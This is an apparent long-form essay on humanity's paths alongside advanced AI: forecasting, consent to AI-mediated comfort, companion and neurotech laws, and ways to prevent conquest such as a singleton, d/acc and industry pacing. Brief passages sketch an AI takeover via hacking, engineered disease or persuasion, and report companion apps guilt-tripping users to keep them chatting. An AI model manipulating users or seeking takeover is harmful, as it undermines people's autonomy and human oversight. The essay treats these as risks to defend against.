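*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's case for pausing work on better AI methods until security and alignment improve. Christiano sees a 50 per cent chance of a disastrous outcome if companies go ahead as fast as they can. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Based on Metaculus's median forecasts for uploads and general AI, a pause would have to last about forty years for uploads to arrive first. People would still have existing AI companions and assistants during a pause, so the first steps of the Lotus-Eater path would continue. Progress might also stall without a ban, and CFG's *The future of AI* includes such an "AI winter" among its five scenarios for policymakers.

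The last outcome is long-term coexistence, with holdouts, people with implants and uploads living under the same laws or in separate territories. Metaculus forecasters expect that, if someone emulates a human brain by 2100, at most about 75,000 people will become uploads in any five-year period, or roughly one in 110,000 of today's population. Their range extends to 15.7 million people. At the expected rate, several kinds of people would exist together for a while. For coexistence to last, the fastest-growing group would have to accept limits, or the others would need defences it could not overcome.

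Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) show in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* that many futures fit neither steady absorption nor conquest. They combined different political, economic, social and technological conditions, removed contradictory combinations, and obtained ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years. Three have stable societies with no growth, two have societies that collapsed and then stabilised, one alternates between growth and collapse, and four keep growing. Only one has rapid growth that could lead to interstellar expansion. They assigned no probabilities to the scenarios and left out human extinction, so this doesn't mean expansion is 10 per cent likely.

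### Can anyone predict this far ahead?

Long-range predictions about technology have a poor record. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of the American historian Henry Adams, who extended the growth of coal extraction into a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that by 2025 progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated that energy use growing by 1 per cent a year would equal the Sun's output in 3,200 years, and saw no reason for growth to slow substantially.

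Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AI's future depend largely on assumptions about history. People disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether progress accelerates or levels off. Knowing how current systems work does not settle these questions, so AI researchers have less authority on them than governments often assume.

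However, recent forecasts of AI have mostly underestimated its progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that two well-known forecasting models underestimated how fast the effective computing power behind AI would grow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. Its example is that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of these problems that year. Forecasters' poor record is therefore a reason for wider uncertainty, not for expecting slow change.

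Forecasts over shorter periods are more reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions with known answers, over periods from hours to years. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts for 2073 can't be tested this way because their outcomes aren't known yet.

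Technical predictions have also held up better than political ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo predicted what the world would be like in 2026. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into systems that reason in writing and then into agents. He was wrong that the internet would split into ideological blocs, and says he was probably wrong that AI persuasion would shift people's political views. If so, he overestimated how easily AI would change what people want, which is relevant to the Lotus-Eater path.

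The prediction that AI will arrive before uploads therefore holds up fairly well against the sceptics' case. It is a technical judgement about which technology is closer, and it would still be true if both dates were wrong by twenty years in the same direction. Predictions about who will control AI, or what voters will tolerate, deserve much less confidence.

Conditional forecasts need particular care because, as Alexander points out, two events can go together without one causing the other. LEAP's experts expect more democracies to fail if AI progress is rapid, but governments that concentrate power might also be the ones that push AI forward fastest. In that case, slowing AI would protect democracy less than the forecast suggests. People can still revise their estimates as they see which conditions hold. For example, if one developer's lead over its rivals grew from month to month, they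 would have reason to expect the World-Eater path sooner, whatever the surveys had predicted.

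## When is consent to the comfortable path good enough, and how could it be protected?

Consent to the comfortable path is good enough when people understand roughly what they are agreeing to, can change their minds without undue hardship, and leave their children free to choose differently. The early steps could meet that standard with better rules than most countries have now. Uploading is much harder to justify, because nobody can reverse it.

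### If everyone agrees and enjoys it

The British philosopher David Pearce would probably set a lower standard. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life and replace it with lifelong well-being. As a hedonist, he judges a life by how it feels to whoever lives it. On that view, the man in Ngo's story loses nothing important when he stops remembering things for himself, as long as he never suffers for it.

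Hedonism is most persuasive for people whose present lives are bad. Someone in constant pain has good reasons to take steps that a healthy critic with close friends would call a decline. Hedonism also doesn't require anyone to tell contented adults that they are wrong about their own lives.

A strict hedonist would object to forced comfort only if the lack of consent made somebody unhappy. Anyone who thinks forced comfort is worse than an equally pleasant future that people choose for themselves values something besides pleasure.

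Pearce's proposal is less like the lotus than it sounds, because he wants people's moods to keep varying around a much higher average, so that they still respond to bad news and care about their old projects. He also doubts that digital computers can be conscious. If he is right, uploading ends a life instead of improving it, and a hedonist should refuse this last step however pleasant it looks from outside.

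### Nozick's machine

Nozick introduced the experience machine thought experiment in 1974, and philosophers have used it to argue against hedonism ever since. A person floats in a tank while the machine stimulates their brain to produce any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, they do not remember plugging in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the 1989 version, in which the choice is whether to plug in for life. In that version, friendly aliens supply machines for everyone, so nobody has to stay out to help others.

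Nozick expected most people to refuse. If only feelings mattered, they would have no reason to refuse, so something else must matter too. He suggested that people want to do things as well as feel that they have done them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in touch with a reality that nobody designed.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this argument as an inference to the best explanation. It is not a proof, because the fact that most people want something, such as money, does not make it good in itself. The argument therefore fails if something other than the value of reality explains the refusals better.

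The Lotus-Eater path doesn't have to cut people off as completely as Nozick's experience machine does. In Ngo's story, Elena is a real person, and she and the man both know that their worlds are virtual. The machine is closer to the life of someone whose only friends are AI characters and who believes that they love him back.

### What people choose when researchers ask them

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 84 per cent of 79 students given Nozick's scenario preferred reality. But about a third of them gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Some cited their responsibilities to others, which Nozick had asked readers to set aside.

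Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student, reversed the scenario. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students to imagine a stranger coming to the door to explain that there had been a mix-up and their whole lives so far had been a computer program. They could stay in the program or return to reality. He varied what he told them about their real lives.

| Scenario | Who answered | Chose the machine |
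|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 79 students | 16% |
| Already inside, real life not described | 24 students | 46% |
| Already inside, real life is in a maximum-security prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Already inside, real life is as a rich artist in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| A stranger has spent half his life inside and enjoyed that half far more | 77 students | 55% |
| The same stranger, but both lives are equally enjoyable | 81 online participants | 10% |
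| Personal offer of a more enjoyable life inside | 140 Americans | 42% |
| The same offer, after all family and friends have accepted their own | 101 Americans | 68% |

De Brigard attributes his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. If people valued reality as much as Nozick thought, most should want to leave a simulation on learning that they had lived their whole lives in one. About half did not, even when told they would be rich in Monaco. Some people who refuse Nozick's offer may therefore want to keep a familiar life, whether or not it is real.

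De Brigard's evidence has weaknesses. He asked only 24 students about each version, and the prison answers are weak evidence because almost anyone would prefer a decent life to a cell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the prison result and doesn't mention the prison, which makes the reversal look much larger than it was. Leaving the machine also meant losing everyone the student knew. Most importantly, the machine is the familiar option in these versions, so the bias towards the familiar now favours staying in it.

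Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris enjoyed the machine half far more and must now choose one for good. A small majority thought he should choose the machine.

That is about 40 percentage points higher than the share who accepted Nozick's original offer. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 16 of those points to removing distracting details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past equally. On this evidence, status quo bias is a real but fairly small part of the explanation. Weijers concludes that the fairer scenario neither refutes nor supports the view that only experiences matter.

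Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone could value reality and still send Boris into the machine because he would be so much happier there. When Rowland made the two lives equally enjoyable, 73 of 81 people chose reality. An objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that participants had no option to answer that the lives were equally good. Only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, so the missing option probably had little effect on the result.

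A more serious objection is that people in Rowland's version give up no happiness by choosing reality, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it just in case. The result shows that people prefer reality under that condition, but not how much happiness they would give up for it. Across all these surveys, most people seem to give reality some weight but would give it up for enough enjoyment. Nozick's argument still holds in a weaker form, which counts against strict hedonism but does not establish that a life in the machine is bad.

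The encyclopedia also describes an experiment in which Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. The share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill changes how people feel about the world without hiding it from them, so this result is a better guide to Pearce's proposal than to life among simulated friends.

The last two rows of the table matter most for a gradual path. Once family and friends had gone, refusing no longer meant keeping them, and accepting at least provided improved imitations of them. So each departure would give the people left behind another reason to follow, much as TikTok's spread across a campus gives students another reason to join. De Brigard's results suggest that many people would stay once they had followed. But if people tend to keep whatever life they already have, their staying is weak evidence that they chose well.

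### The choice changes the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it, and they say that they love it and that no human can understand what it is like. She cannot work out whether she would enjoy it, because she has never experienced anything similar. She also cannot rely on her present values, because becoming a vampire would replace them and remove any disgust she now feels at drinking blood.

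A neural lace or an upload could present the same problem. The person deciding cannot know what the new life is like, and the person who emerges may no longer care about what the original person feared losing. Asking people who have already made the change whether they are content may therefore settle little, as it would with Homer's sailors after they ate the lotus.

The usual reply is that people already make such choices. Nobody knows what parenthood is like until they have a child, and it often changes what they care about most, yet few would say that consent to it is invalid. Paul herself suggests that people can choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they will become. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that they weigh the values of their past, present and possible future selves instead of letting one self decide.

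These replies show that a change of values does not by itself invalidate consent. But prospective parents can talk to people who regret having children as well as people who do not, and no company shapes their new preferences to hold their attention. The defect in consent is more serious when the seller influences the new preferences and profits from them, and when people come to want a product more while liking it less, as nearly a quarter of participants did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

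### People adapt to whatever they have

In 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 of their neighbours and 29 people who had become paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the neighbours and took less pleasure in everyday events. The paralysed people were less happy than the neighbours but still rated their happiness above the middle of the scale. Later studies found that people adapt less completely. More than five years after winning, for example, Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their lives than other players.

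Adaptation could make both the pleasures and the losses of the Lotus-Eater path harder to judge. A companion that delights someone in the first month may later only keep them from missing it. People who have made no important decisions for ten years might no longer miss making them. The political theorist Jon Elster compared such adjustments to the reaction of the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

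But everyone's preferences have adapted to their circumstances, so if adaptation were enough to discount a person's satisfaction, we would have to discount everyone's. Someone may prize hard work and self-reliance because they grew up with no alternative. Disability activists also object, with good reason, when outsiders dismiss a disabled person's satisfaction as mere adjustment.

A better test might be to ask people who know both lives, and can still return to either, which they prefer. John Stuart Mill used a similar test to decide which pleasures were better. The test works for a headset that people can put away for a month, but not for the sailors, who no longer want to go back, or for an upload, who cannot go back.

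### Those not yet born cannot agree

A generation that hands its decisions to machines also chooses for its descendants, who may never learn the skills or keep the institutions they would need to choose again. This would matter even if the descendants were content, because they would have had no say in the arrangement.

But nobody has ever agreed to the world they were born into. Earlier generations committed later ones to writing, cities and mains electricity, and few people think they should have waited for permission. Parfit also pointed out that a society's choices affect who is born. A society on the Lotus-Eater path would bring different people together at different times, and so have different children from a society that refused. Those children could hardly complain that the choice had made them worse off, since without it they would not exist.

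These replies rule out requiring everyone's consent, but they don't rule out a weaker requirement. In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", which means adults should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. A society could adopt a great deal of new technology and still respect this right if it kept other ways of living available.

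The same right creates a problem for holdouts. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Amish people choose baptism as young adults, and roughly 85 to 90 per cent of those who grow up in the community stay. But leaving is hard for someone with eight years of schooling whose friends and relatives are nearly all Amish. If a similar share of people who grew up with neural implants kept them, that would be no better evidence of free choice.

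### Would a comfortable world still have a purpose?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do anything physically possible and society has used it well. People would lose paid work, but the larger change would be having no practical reason to make an effort at anything. For example, machines might raise children better than parents do, and a pill could replace exercise.

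Bostrom thinks many things could still make life worth living. People could feel far greater pleasure, have richer experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also take on artificial purposes, like a mountaineer who climbs a peak that a helicopter could reach. Some purposes might even remain natural. For example, if a woman wants her grandson to sing at her funeral, a machine can't do it for him.

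This is a good answer to the charge that comfort must be empty. It is weaker as a defense of the Lotus-Eater path because Bostrom assumes most of the difficult part, that people are safe and nobody exploits them. Before people reached that condition, companies selling artificial purposes would profit from the compelling ones, whether or not these were good for anyone.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks a future could go wrong even if everyone in it were happy. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, he argues that keeping humanity human should matter as much as keeping it alive. *Brave New World* is a dystopia, he writes, because its happy citizens lack human relationships and human ways of living. A future civilisation passes his "Shakespeare Test" if it still resembles anything in Shakespeare's plays and can still appreciate them.

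Hoel rejects three futures on this basis. Parents might edit their children's genes for competitive advantage and produce people who despise everybody else. Machines that aren't conscious might replace people. Or brain interfaces might join individuals into a group mind. He supports this last fear with evidence from patients who sometimes behave as if they had two minds after surgeons cut the connection between the halves of their brain. If weakening a connection can divide a mind, strengthening one between two people's brains might merge their minds, and the individuals would disappear. He suggests that people organise, as workers do in a union, instead of linking brains to compete with AI, as Musk proposes.

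The test is more permissive than it seems. Hoel would accept people who had abolished disease and death, provided Shakespeare still meant something to them. The test might even pass lotus-eaters who spent their evenings at a perfect simulation of the Globe Theatre. Hoel concedes that "human" is a subjective standard and that a human future would include racism and perhaps another holocaust. A commenter replies that people should edit out human short-sightedness because it is wiping out other species and endangering civilisation.

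If nobody can judge an inhuman future by human standards, as Hoel claims, he cannot call it a horror. At most, he has a reason not to enter it irreversibly. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord challenged such views in 2006 with their "reversal test". Anyone who thinks changing human nature in either direction would be bad should explain why its present state is about right. Hoel could answer that people's relationships and traditions have grown up around that state. That would be a reason for caution, but not for keeping everything as it is.

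Some people welcome machine successors. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* gathers their case from older books, including *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who describes machines as humanity's descendants. He thinks a person is a pattern that could continue in any material, and that "the rest is jelly". On this view, insisting that the future belong to biological humans is mere prejudice in favour of one species. More recently, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has argued that people should prepare for succession instead of fearing it.

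Successionists are right that a good future need not contain creatures like us. Few people mind being outlived by wiser descendants. But The New Atlantis objects that nobody can tell whether the successors' world would be good, just as a distant lemur-like ancestor could not have imagined a good human life. Even if that world were good, the successors' happiness would not give them a right to displace living people.

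### Safeguards that follow from the defects

People need to be able to undo a choice that changes them. Developers could offer a removable headset before an implant, and surgeons could refuse to implant anything they could not safely remove or switch off. Employers could keep a way of doing each job without the device for as long as some staff wanted to work that way.

People may also decide differently during a break from a product than while they are still using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The group became slightly happier and, after the payments ended, used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

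Waiting periods should be longer for steps that are harder to undo. Two weeks might be enough for a companion subscription, while destroying a brain to upload it could require years and several interviews. But on the Lotus-Eater path, no single step may seem large enough to justify a wait. A yearly review would address this better. People would spend a month off everything they had adopted so far, then decide whether to return to it.

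People might not want the break when it came. In another episode of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens, and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Some psychiatric patients sign similar instructions for future crises. Someone could likewise authorise a friend to switch off their implant for a month, even if they later objected. A permanent break would give the user's earlier self too much power over their later self, who may have changed for good reasons. It seems fairer to let the user decide after the month whether to switch the implant back on.

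A right to leave is useful only if people have somewhere to go and enough to live on there. They would need to take their records with them, and makers would have to guarantee funding for the removal and repair of implants even if they went bankrupt. Someone whose friends all used a service might also need a way to arrange for the group to leave together. An upload could not return to its body, so at best it could have the right to move to another host, to pause, or to end its own life.

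Communities that live without the technology would help with both adaptation and the unborn. They would keep skills and institutions in use, take in people who gave the technology up, and let everyone see what it had changed. Governments could support them cheaply by keeping human-staffed clinics, paper forms and schools that teach without AI. In return, the communities would have to give their children enough education to join the majority. Protecting the communities from attack is a separate problem.

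Limits on design address the seller's influence over users' preferences. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that popular companion apps answered roughly two in five goodbyes with tactics such as trying to make users feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these messages increased chatting after the goodbye by up to fourteen times, often out of curiosity or anger. Banning these tactics would take nothing from people who enjoyed the conversation and wanted to leave. Banning all warmth would be a mistake, because it would also remove the short-term relief companions provide.

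### Laws on companions

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, mostly requires companies to inform users and respond to crises. Under *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), operators must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

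Before passing SB 243, California lawmakers removed the rule most relevant to attachment, which would have barred chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or prompting people to use them more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* analyses an early version of the bill that included this rule. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee still refers to manipulative strategies for maximising engagement.

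California has since gone much further for children. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets default limits that only a parent can change. A child may chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, with notifications and long-term memory switched off. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children, claiming to have feelings, flattering them excessively, discouraging breaks, or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Fines can reach $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation.

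The evidence supports some of these rules better than others. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth increased attachment, but memory did not make models more engaging. The participants were adults, and children may respond differently.

Adults get these protections only if an operator chooses not to check ages, because it must then apply the children's rules to everyone. The law takes effect in January 2027, but most of its new duties start in July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Because the law also deletes SB 243's rules for minors, California may go six months without either the old break reminders or the new time limits.

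China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, protect adults as well as minors. They apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, but not to customer service, work assistants or education. Under Article 8, as Just Security describes it, providers may not cater to users excessively in ways that induce dependence or damage their real relationships, or manipulate them into decisions against their own interests. Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

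Providers also may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). They must remind users of any age to take a break after two hours and intervene with a pop-up message when someone shows signs of dependence, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). To detect those signs, companies must monitor people's most private conversations, and the Chinese state can obtain the records.

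The Chinese rules have already changed what companies sell. Two of the largest AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, withdrew their user-created companions in July, and Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. Users protested at losing their chat histories, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Doubao planned to make the data unrecoverable after 15 October. Some of those users may have been dependent, but a company and a government decided to take their companions away, and they had only a few months to save what they could.

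It is too early to tell whether either country's rules reduce dependence. California's first official reports are due from July 2027 and will count how often chatbots referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in distress or because companies detect distress more often, so it will be a poor measure of attachment.

Earlier limits on gaming give reason to doubt that time limits work. In 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. They could not separate children from adults, so they may have missed a smaller effect on children. But children can borrow an adult's account, and they could do the same with a chatbot unless operators checked ages repeatedly.

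### Laws on devices that read the brain

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and full transparency, advises against non-medical use by children and young people, and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. It also calls on governments to regulate products that might influence behaviour or encourage addiction. It is not binding, so any effect depends on the national laws that follow.

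Chile acted earlier, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the change, then bought a headset that records electrical activity in the brain, made by the American company Emotiv. He complained that the company kept his recordings on its servers and that he could not export them without paying for a licence. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymized the data before using it for research.

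In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the authorities to examine the device. The court held that research on such data needs specific consent, which a customer does not give by accepting general terms. The ruling is the clearest sign so far that a neurorights law can be enforced, and it rejects the thin consent that much of the Lotus-Eater path could rest on. But Girardi's headset only read his brain, and he could take it off. The court did not have to decide what consent would be enough for an implant that also writes to the brain and could change how its user feels about keeping it.

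## What could prevent conquest, and at what cost?

Conquest would be difficult if one authority had power over everyone, if attacks usually failed, or if the strongest parties agreed to limit themselves and share the gains. But an authority that nobody can challenge might become a tyranny. Good defences protect only what people already own, so faster-growing neighbours can still claim everything else. Agreements tend to collapse once one party expects to win without them.

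Consumer laws on companions and brain data would not help much, because they work only on companies that obey the courts.

### One authority above everyone

A singleton would prevent conquest by keeping everyone else too weak to attempt it. As Bostrom explains in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), it could stop any threat to its own supremacy and would control taxes and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

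Bostrom makes the best-known case for such an authority. He argues that it could end arms races, prevent a wasteful race to settle space, and counter harmful evolution by changing which ways of life succeed. He also argues that a singleton created before anyone had a decisive lead might share the benefits more fairly than one created afterwards by the winner.

Bostrom also says the main danger of a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single country goes wrong, its people can emigrate or copy a better-run neighbour, and other states can overtake it or intervene. None of this would be possible under a singleton, because there would be no independent states outside it. He suggests that a good singleton might choose to keep a variety of societies within it, but they would exist only with its permission. Trying to create a singleton by force could also start the war it was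 supposed to prevent.

Whether one authority is safer than many depends on how easy conquest is. Suppose each of ten independent states has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. The chance that at least one does is 65 per cent, but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. A singleton with the same 10 per cent chance would be safer than the ten states if the first tyranny could conquer all the others, but far more dangerous if tyrannies could not conquer their neighbours. The singleton's risk would probably be higher than each state's, because control of the whole world would attract more ambitious people than control of one country.

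### Making attacks fail

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wants to make conquest harder without putting anyone in charge. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones and spreading them widely. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, and that when it is hard, people may accept a protector who then stays in power permanently.

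His main example is a pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the new virus in the air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions within weeks. Air filters have already slowed the spread, and the outbreak ends after about 60 per cent of people wear masks when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. If each case would otherwise infect two people and these precautions worked perfectly, each would infect only 0.8 on average, so the disease would die out without anyone having to force the other 40 per cent to comply.

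The same approach applies to a takeover by AI, which Buterin expects would use hacking, engineered disease or persuasion. Secure software, clean air and better ways to check claims would make these attacks harder, whoever was behind them. These defenses would also cost a lot of public money, because companies earn little from protection that everyone gets whether or not they pay for it.

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that superintelligence may arrive before the world can rebuild its defences. Some AI safety researchers expect it within about six years, which would be too soon. He therefore supports making the users, suppliers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it causes. But he considers armed forces the most likely source of a disaster, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

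If liability were not enough, Buterin would fit industrial AI chips with a device that stops them unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. An approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its army. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

This gives a decentralised strategy a central off switch. The three bodies could stop machines but not direct them, so the switch would be much less useful to a tyrant than an army would be. But any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and anyone who had secretly built chips without the device would gain from the shutdown. Buterin calls both liability and the switch stopgaps, because he expects whatever runs on a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

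Selection would also continue. The forum post *reply to vitalik on d acc* doubts that a culture of building only defensive technology would last until 2200 if people's incentives changed. Even if it did, people with perfect defences could still become a tiny minority. Brain-computer interfaces seem unlikely to let people keep pace with AI for long, although Buterin hopes that people will eventually become part of superintelligence by connecting ever more closely to AI.

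### Limits that the strongest accept

A race for a decisive advantage, like a war, could ruin both sides, so rivals might prefer a guaranteed share of what is at stake. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy made such a deal in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited their battleships, ships large enough for rivals to count. The treaty stopped an expensive building race, although the navies then competed over cruisers. In 1934, twelve years after signing, Japan gave notice that it would leave. It had accepted a limit of three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States.

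Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is currently the most prominent advocate of limits within the AI industry. In September, he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He wanted AI companies to have outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments to set the pace together with industry, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

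Two days later, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. But by the end of the month, he and six AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The White House is considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

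In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI. They would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators with the same access as employees. The government could block risky training as well as releases. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

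Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed training its next model from November to at least January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei still rejects a general pause. He thinks it would be unworkable, would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

#### Too little, or too convenient?

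Some critics think these limits are far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes, optimistically, that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, and the proposed legal wait would add about 12 to 18 months.

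Even those figures may be too high, because older models could continue the research during each wait. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Other critics suspect that the rules would protect the companies that ask for them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Mandatory testing does favour large companies. A $20 million testing programme would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, but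 20 per cent if it is $100 million.

Parts of the plan would burden Anthropic, though. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports Amodei's request that American states remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite.

A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, could also reduce the leader's advantage. If capabilities doubled every month, a wait that halved a six-month lead would leave the leader's AI eight times as capable as its rival's, instead of 64 times. That would make conquest harder, although the leader would lose less time if its older models kept working.

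Karpf also asks who should set the pace, and voluntary promises leave that decision to the companies. In June, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said Elon Musk would never slow down. According to Karpf, Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but agreeing with an essay doesn't commit him to anything.

#### Agreement between states

Britain wants governments to set common rules. Prime Minister Andy Burnham will seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

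Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first aim. Britain's AI Security Institute warned Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

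Britain will put this agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China, home to most of the companies it would restrain. By early December, neither the compact nor Amodei's proposals had become binding anywhere.

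The United States and China have taken a small first step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. But he also wants to keep advanced chips from China, so he is asking China to cooperate with a rival that intends to stay ahead. Buterin objects to a harsher version of this strategy, in which the United States would race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. He would instead limit everyone equally. Equal limits are fairer and give the weaker side less reason to strike early, but the stronger side has to give up more.

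Amodei's principles and Burnham's four aims also restrict what developers may do but do not divide what they gain. A country that expects to receive nothing from another's superintelligence has good reason to keep building its own. A treaty that gave every signatory a fixed share of the income from advanced AI would weaken that reason, as long as the leading country could not cancel the payments after winning.

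### Checks on the people in charge

A treaty between states does not protect citizens from their own leaders, who could use AI to seize power at home. Most safeguards in large organisations are designed to restrain subordinates rather than leaders. For example, American officers must act in pairs to launch a nuclear missile, but the president alone can order the launch.

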